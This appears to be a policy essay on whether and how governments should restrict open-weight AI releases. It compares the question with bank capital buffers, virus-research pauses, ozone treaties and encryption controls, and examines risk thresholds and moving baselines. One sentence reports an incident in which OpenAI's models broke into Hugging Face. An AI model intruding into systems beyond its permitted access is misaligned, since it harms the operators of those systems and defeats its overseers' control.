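Bank regulators have a numerical guide for deciding when to act. Banks absorb losses with capital, which is money from their owners and retained profits. After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, regulators created the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that national authorities can require when lending grows dangerously fast and release when losses occur.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) bases the guide on how far private credit has risen above its long-term trend relative to the economy:

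gap = 100 × credit / GDP − trend

The guide converts this gap, in percentage points, into a buffer:

- If the gap is 2 or less, the buffer is zero.
- If the gap is between 2 and 10, the buffer is 0.3125 × (gap − 2).
- If the gap is 10 or more, the buffer is 2.5.

The buffer is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. In the first quarter of 2006, British private credit was 134.3% of GDP and its trend was 128.1%. Under the guide, that gap of 6.2 points would have meant a recommended buffer of about 1.3%.

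Britain's gap first passed 2 points in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the crisis. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, so they would have had time to raise the capital. However, the Basel Committee chose the thresholds by studying past crises, including this one, so the guide may perform worse in future than its record suggests. The guide would also have missed some crises that came from abroad. Germany's gap, for example, averaged about −11 points in the year before its banks got into trouble in 2007.

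The guide is only a starting point. Authorities are supposed to review the evidence at least quarterly, use their own judgement and explain their decisions. A 2013 directive put the Basel guidance into EU law (European Systemic Risk Board [ESRB], 2014).

### How often bank regulators followed the guide

*From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) found that European authorities mostly did not base their decisions on the guide. Across the EU countries, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023, there was no significant relationship between the buffers the guide recommended and the buffers authorities set, and the rules-based approach explained only about 5% of the variation in actual buffers. *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?* (Herz and Keller, 2023) also found that the credit gap was not crucial to decisions.

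This doesn't mean regulators generally ignored alarms. The ESRB (2018) reported that the guide pointed to inaction in most countries, because their credit gaps were deeply negative after the crisis. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2019) explained that a long credit boom biases the gap downwards for years afterwards. In Döme and Sigmund's data, authorities set buffers averaging 0.30%, compared with 0.16% under the guide. Authorities were therefore more cautious than the guide on average, though not necessarily in the countries where it pointed to a buffer.

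Even so, they built up little capital before the next crisis. The ECB's *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build up resilience early* puts the EU's aggregate buffer at only 0.3% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2019. Germany announced a 0.25% buffer that year but released it in March 2020 because of the pandemic, before it took effect. Gischer and Herz suggest that Germany acted late because three institutions had to agree. US regulators have never set the buffer above zero, according to bankregblog.

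Authorities in several countries now require a small buffer even in normal times, without waiting for signs of excessive credit, so that they can release it in a crisis. Döme and Sigmund found that countries with this policy set buffers about one percentage point higher than the others. Buffers also tended to be higher where banks did not help fund their own supervisor, though the evidence for this is weaker.

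Acting on the guide could have been worthwhile. Döme and Sigmund estimate that if EU countries had followed it before 2008, banks would have had up to €287 billion more capital by the end of 2006. Governments later spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions.

A capital buffer imposed late can still help if banks raise the capital before they take losses, because the buffer also covers loans they have already made. The regulator knows which banks hold those loans and can inspect their accounts. A government has no comparable way to make every holder of a published model add safeguards to it.

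### The pause in funding for virus research

The US government paused some virus research after alarming events, without using a numerical threshold. Two research groups had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. According to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, this work made headlines in 2012 and prompted researchers to halt H5N1 research for a year. In 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room.

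On 17 October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause took effect immediately because federal agencies control their own grants. Agencies could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security. The government could only encourage researchers who had private funding or existing federal grants to stop. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed.

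Deciding what should replace the pause took much longer than planned. Officials expected to spend six months getting expert advice and three writing a policy. The advisers delivered their final recommendations in May 2016, 19 months after the pause began, and the pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months. The health department then began reviewing the riskiest proposals individually before funding them.

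In May 2024, the White House issued a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered a new pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. He also asked for a plan to cover research without federal funding, on which the 2014 pause was not binding.

The 2014 pause had no fixed expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* notes that it was to last until the executive branch adopted a new policy. Delay in adopting one therefore kept the research on hold and put the burden on scientists. Under the monitor-first approach, delay puts the burden on the possible victims of misuse instead, because developers remain free to publish.

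Stopping an experiment is like stopping a model before release, because nothing dangerous is public yet. The earlier dispute over publishing the ferret studies is a closer match for open weights. In December 2011, US government advisers asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that could help someone reproduce the viruses. The advisers changed their minds in March 2012, and both papers appeared later that year. The Dutch government also required one of the researchers, Ron Fouchier, to get an export licence before he published in *Science*. It granted the licence, and once the paper was published, officials could not control who read it. Readers still needed a laboratory and considerable skill to use the paper, whereas a published model is ready to run.

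### Scheduled reviews of ozone-depleting chemicals

By the mid-1980s, scientists had linked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, to damage to the ozone layer. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments agreed to cooperate on research and monitoring but set no limits on the chemicals. Two years later, they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to freeze and then halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. These limits were modest, but governments could tighten them later.

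The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires its member countries to assess its controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. Members can then adjust the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. They must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limits bind every member, including those that voted against them.

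Members of the Montreal Protocol have adjusted its controls at seven meetings. In London in 1990, they agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000. The text, as reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission, also scheduled a 1992 review to consider moving faster. At their 1992 meeting, they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. *Adjustments to Annex A of The Montreal Protocol* (1997) states that later changes were also based on the scheduled assessments.

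Even without the time needed for the science, this process takes about a year, which is longer than recent estimates of the lag between closed and open models. Members must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting, and an adjustment normally takes effect six months after they receive official notice of it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

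The protocol worked despite the slowness because people could keep using CFCs only if factories kept producing them. Every year of reduced production prevented some damage, even though the gases already in the atmosphere would last for decades. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* gives projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. A relatively small number of companies made the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Open-weight models differ from CFCs because anyone with a copy of the published weights can make more copies without a factory.

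### Encryption controls, which ran in reverse

In the early 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials worried that foreign governments, criminals and terrorists would use it to hide their communications from American intelligence agencies. They generally approved mass-market software for export only if its keys, the secret numbers that unlock messages, were no longer than 40 bits. A longer key has many more possible values, so it takes longer to guess.

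Some strong encryption spread despite the export controls. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. People posted it online, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators considered charging Zimmermann with illegal export but dropped the case in 1996. The controls didn't cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

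Keys of the permitted lengths also became easier to break. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one, so at the same speed a comparable search for a 40-bit key would take about three seconds.

The government relaxed the controls in stages. President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department in 1996. Commerce then allowed exports with 56-bit keys if companies promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys, and it dropped that condition in 1998. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. American companies argued that they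 were losing business to these competitors because of the rules.

In January 2000, the Commerce Department allowed companies to export mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. People who published open-source encryption code only had to send the government a copy or its internet address by the time they posted it. Court challenges to the licensing of source code had added to the pressure for change. These changes came more than eight years after the release of PGP. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the weak encryption designed to meet the old export limits, which attackers could exploit to break into secure connections.

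Encryption is the only one of the five cases in which people could copy the restricted item perfectly at almost no cost. The case suggests that controls become much less effective once good foreign substitutes are available. But a skilled programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, while training a leading AI model takes scarce chips and a great deal of money. A restriction on weights could therefore stay effective for longer, provided that it covered all the leading developers. Encryption also mainly protected its users, so its spread had large security benefits that the spread of a model capable of helping with weapons might not have.

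Governments can reverse a mistaken restriction, but not the publication of weights. When the Commerce Department relaxed its encryption export controls in 2000, foreigners could start buying American encryption. Restricting first is still not always right, because those controls had harmed American companies and users for years.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Numerical trigger | Power already in law | Duty to decide | Does late action help? |
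|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | No | Yes | Only after a temporary ban, before it expires | Yes, because users need new supplies |
| Bank capital | Yes, as a guide | Yes | Regular reviews | Yes, if it comes before the losses |
| Virus research | No | Yes, over federal grants | No fixed deadline | Yes, for experiments not yet done |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | No, although the limits are numerical | Yes, for chemicals already covered | Regular assessments, but no duty to tighten limits | Yes, because it reduces later emissions |
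| Encryption | Key length determined which exports needed a licence | Yes | No fixed deadline | Very little for published code |

Governments acted fastest when they already had the legal power to do so. The DEA banned drugs within weeks or months of giving notice, and federal agencies stopped new grants on the day they announced the pause. Having a numerical trigger mattered less. European bank regulators had a precise formula but mostly set their buffers on other grounds, and the Montreal Protocol's members repeatedly tightened limits without a formula.

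Regular assessments seem to have helped in the ozone case by putting the question back on the agenda even when there was no emergency. Bank regulators also had regular reviews but often left the buffer at zero, so a duty to review doesn't ensure action, especially if the indicator is unreliable or several institutions have to agree. Five cases can't establish which feature matters most, because the industries, costs and politics differed so much.

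The comparison between drugs and open-weight models is weakest when restrictions come late. Suppose a drug and a model would each cause a constant amount of harm per year for five years if left unrestricted. If a ban on the drug prevents half of all later harm, it prevents 50% of the total when it starts immediately and 40% when it starts a year late. Suppose a restriction on the model prevents all of the harm if it comes before publication, but only 5% of later harm once people have copies. It then prevents about 5% of the total if it comes the day after publication and 4% if it comes a year after. In this example, delaying the drug ban by a year loses a fifth of its benefit, while delaying the model restriction until the day after publication loses about 95%.

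A government that failed to restrict one model before its release could still restrict the next, more capable one, much as the DEA moved from banning individual fentanyl-related drugs to banning the whole class. But this limits further harm only if the next model would add something important to what people can already do with the first.

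## Why monitoring may never lead to a restriction, and what could change that

A government can track open-weight models carefully and have the legal power to stop a release, yet never use that power. Several arguments suggest that the monitor-first approach will end this way, though each has weaknesses. Never restricting could even be the right result.

### No agreed threshold

NTIA wanted officials to compare indicators "against specified thresholds", but left those for the government to develop. More than two years later, the government has published none for open-weight models. Without them, officials can respond to any worrying result by asking for more tests, and opponents can call any restriction premature.

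A capability threshold alone might not settle whether to restrict a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established risk management usually has explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable, whereas AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. Two officials could agree that a model had reached a threshold and still disagree about whether the likely harm justified a restriction.

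But governments can act without a published threshold, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Anthropic's closed models in June 2026. An agreed threshold wouldn't guarantee action, since officials can depart from it, as European bank regulators mostly did with their official guide. Its main effect would be to make it harder for officials to ignore a warning unnoticed.

### Proof that comes too late

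Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that the dangers of open models may become clear only after a major misuse. Testing before release helps, but Tse and colleagues point out that it can't determine how much harm a model will eventually cause. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, whose better reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who got around its safeguards.

This problem is less serious if a government accepts earlier evidence, such as tests of closed models or incidents involving them. In one such incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which showed what an open model with the same abilities might do.

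### The rising baseline

Suppose 5% of people who attempt a dangerous task succeed without AI. A government restricts a new open model only if it would raise the success rate by at least 5 percentage points over the rate with existing models. Developers then release five open models, each slightly better than the last.

| Open model | Success rate | Increase over previous rate | Increase over the original 5% |
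|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 13% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third | 17% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth | 21% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Fifth | 25% | 4 points | 20 points |

The success rate is now five times as high, but no model has crossed the threshold. If the government had instead capped the increase at 10 points over the original rate, it would have stopped the third model.

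The moving baseline also favours frequent releases. If developers had skipped every other model, each increase would have been 8 points and the first release would have crossed the threshold. Measuring increases in relative terms would make later models look even safer. The first model raises the success rate by 80% and the fifth by only 19%, although both add the same number of successes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends measuring the increase in absolute terms.

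Developers already use moving baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks compared their models' risks with those of competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also note that two models with different strengths could be more dangerous together than either alone, which a comparison between them would miss.

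OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows how much a risk assessment depends on its baseline. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger version of gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Other open models did about as well, so gpt-oss seemed to add little risk. But the results look much more worrying if the baseline is a novice without AI, because the best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Transformer reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

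The moving baseline correctly measures what a government could achieve by stopping one release. Once the fourth model in the example is public, stopping the fifth prevents an increase of only 4 points. But a rule that stopped the third model and all later ones would have kept the success rate at 13% instead of 25%. Officials who judge each release separately never consider that 12-point benefit. A jump as large as the one from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro could still cross a moving threshold.

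### Foreign models

Any US restriction can seem pointless while Chinese developers publish comparable models. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that trying to deny China open weights would do little harm to its laboratories but would burden research and low-cost cyber defence elsewhere. Five senators warn in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that unpredictable restrictions on American models could also push customers towards Chinese ones.

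MacCarthy replies that people usually get open models through a site such as Hugging Face or run them on an American cloud service, both of which US law can regulate. He compares a ban with gun control, which governments enforce even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison works for ordinary businesses and casual misuse but is weaker for a well-organised group, because it needs only one copy of a model.

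The foreign-models argument is strongest when the best open models come from abroad, as they do now. If an American developer were about to publish a much more capable model, a restriction could delay public access to its capabilities until foreign developers caught up. The argument also becomes self-fulfilling if every government allows publication because it expects the others to. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the same danger among companies, which might each behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to.

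China may not want to release every model openly either. Dawn quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that China won't want models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos to be open if people consider them risky.

### More users and investors

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to support open-weight models. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both mostly offer closed models.

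Use has grown quickly too. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 1.2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024, and that models from Chinese laboratories accounted for more than 45% by April 2026. Every business that builds on an open model has a reason to oppose restrictions on the next version. The people a restriction would protect are harder to organise, because most of them don't know they are at risk.

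However, a restriction on a new model leaves businesses with the copies they already have, so it harms them less than a ban on existing models would. Heavy use can also prompt a restriction. A U.S. Senate letter to the Commerce Secretary cites an estimate that nearly 80% of US startups build on Chinese models, and treats this dependence as a security concern.

Voters may also act as a counterweight to the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. It is unclear how many were thinking about dangerous models rather than other concerns, such as electricity bills.

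### The time-consistency problem

A government can't make people believe its promise to act if it will prefer not to when the time comes. Economists call this a time-consistency problem. In a standard example, a government says it won't build flood defences on a flood plain, to discourage people from building houses there. People expect it to give in, so they build the houses anyway. Once there are enough houses, the government's best choice is to protect them.

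A promise to restrict open weights could fail in the same way, even if the officials who make it are sincere. Suppose that when the government makes the promise, a restriction would prevent $3 billion of expected harm and cost users $1 billion. By the time a model crosses the threshold, so many companies rely on new open models that the cost has risen to $5 billion. The government now prefers to let the developer publish. Investors could foresee this, so the promise never discouraged them, and their investment helped raise the cost.

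A government can also change its mind for good reasons. If better defences had reduced the expected harm to $500 million, not restricting would be sensible even at the original cost. Outsiders can tell good reasons from bad ones only if officials have said in advance what evidence would change their decision.

### Why never restricting could be right

The *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. In the example of the five models, defences that blocked four in five otherwise successful attempts would bring the success rate back from 25% to 5%. Kapoor and colleagues say that anyone estimating marginal risk should anticipate such defences, including those that use open models.

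Stout argues that open models that run locally may be the only affordable way to protect billions of devices from phishing and other attacks. Most of the devices' owners can't pay $200 a month for a leading closed model. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the systems from its AI cyber defence competition as open source partly for this reason.

Defence may be much harder in biology than in cybersecurity. In his answer to the Nvidia letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials. Developing and distributing a defence would take years. So even if a government is right never to restrict open models over their cyber capabilities, it could be wrong to treat biological capabilities the same way.

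The lack of a restriction is reassuring only if the monitoring could have led to one. Low scores would be good news if officials had published a threshold and tested every leading open model against it. Without public thresholds or measurements of how far open models trail closed ones in helping someone make a biological weapon, the lack of a restriction is weak evidence of safety.

The export controls on Anthropic's closed models are the best evidence that this administration would act quickly on a warning, even if doing so disrupted customers. A restriction on open weights could be easier in one respect, because it would come before release and so wouldn't interrupt anyone's use of the model.

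But stopping an open release would mean acting against a technology the administration strongly supports, and the June episode may have strengthened that support. Dawn reports that the shutdown increased interest in open models among companies that didn't want to lose access again. It also reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June, although much of the fall probably came before the controls.

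### What companies and critics want

The Nvidia letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and supports rigorous evaluation, but it opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions" and calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". It doesn't specify when a restriction would stop being premature, or whether a dangerous test result would count as a demonstrated harm. If only actual attacks count, this standard could not justify restricting the first dangerous model until someone had used it in an attack.

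Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He considers models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and thinks banning US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about malicious users. But he wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and says testing should settle such questions. He doesn't say in the reply what should happen to an open model that fails the tests.

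The Straits Times points out that Nvidia and Anthropic both have commercial interests in the debate. Open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a few large developers, while Anthropic earns money from closed models that compete with open ones. Mandatory tests could burden Anthropic's open competitors more than Anthropic itself, because open models need safeguards that survive modification. These interests are a reason to check both companies' claims, but they don't make either company wrong.

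By December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was using more cautious language. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* quotes him as saying that both open and closed models should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards". Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, where people can download versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro that lack safeguards, so the company could introduce some of these measures itself.

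In December, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for enterprise software companies, also urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), published in August, argues that restricting the use of open models would raise costs and reduce competition. BSA wants governments to hold organisations responsible for how they deploy a model, regardless of how the developer released it. That approach works against a bank that uses a model carelessly, but not against an anonymous criminal. BSA does support some safeguards, and in July it asked the Senate Commerce Committee for narrowly tailored ones for frontier models that pose national security risks (BSA, 2026).

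MacCarthy agrees with the industry that banning open models as a category would be a terrible idea, but he wants the government to review them like closed ones. He also accepts that a review means little unless the government can ban a model that fails, a point Amodei's answer leaves open. Of these positions, his is the closest to a working version of the monitor-first approach, but it also gives the industry a reason to worry that a review could become a ban.

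### Possible repairs

| Repair | Argument it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | No agreed threshold; rising baseline | May become outdated or easy to game |
| Duty to decide or explain | Government prefers to wait | Staff time and possible disclosure of sensitive information |
| Powers enacted in advance | Proof comes too late | Officials could misuse them |
| Graduated responses | Users and investors resist | Officials may stop at the mildest step |
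| Expiry dates | Government prefers to wait; users resist | Uncertainty for developers |
| Independent monitor | Officials can ignore or hide a warning | Money and access to confidential information |

A published threshold would solve the rising-baseline problem only if it also set a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to state whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Governments should also state which comparison they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a fixed standard could put a developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline could also lead governments to restrict a model that better defences had made harmless, so officials should be able to revise it when they can show that defences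 have improved.

Under a duty to decide or explain, officials would have to respond publicly within a set time after a model crossed the threshold. They could still choose not to act, but having to defend that choice would make it politically harder. In August, the five senators made a related request, asking the administration to explain within 30 days how it decides to restrict models, including its criteria, decision timelines and appeals process. Officials could meet a duty to explain with standard phrases, so the law should require them to state the test result and what further evidence would lead them to act.

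Enacting powers in advance would save time but wouldn't make officials willing to use them. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei asks Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of models that have become too powerful to contain easily. A power like this could also keep a model's weights private before a planned open release. The senators want a statute partly because they consider the administration's June action opaque and unpredictable, so the law would also need clear criteria and a right of appeal.

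Congress may be more willing to pass such a law after the midterms, in which Democrats won majorities in both chambers. But Lau and colleagues put those majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These measures could improve monitoring, but they wouldn't give the government the power to stop a release.

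Graduated responses make the promise more believable because the first step costs less than a full restriction. In the earlier example, the government wouldn't impose a $5 billion restriction to prevent $3 billion of harm. But it might impose a 60-day hold that cost $200 million and gave officials time to find out whether the harm was that large. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers that let developers release a model more openly if they have shown it is safe. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier. Since open models usually trail closed ones, those checks would rarely apply, even to a dangerous model. The tiers should therefore depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with closed models.

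Expiry dates could apply to both restrictions and exemptions. A restriction that ends after six months unless officials renew it is easier for users to accept, and the government has to keep justifying it. If the exemption of open-weight models from the US review also expired, officials would have to give reasons for renewing it, and waiting would no longer favour publication. But regular deadlines would make it harder for companies to plan, and renewals could become routine.

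An independent monitor could publish test results and announce when a model had crossed a threshold, even if the government preferred silence. Williams and colleagues point out that companies often lack reliable information about their competitors' safeguards, so the monitor would be better placed than developers to compare models. The monitor would need secure funding and legal access to unreleased models. CAISI currently has neither, and the White House can tell it not to publish. If the monitor could only report, elected officials would still decide whether to restrict a model, which is appropriate because a restriction would have large economic costs.

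None of these changes would stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights. Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it would also be a victim of them. MacCarthy likewise favours talks on narrow, technical risks. The two governments could start by agreeing on one biological test and the score at which both would hold back a model's weights.
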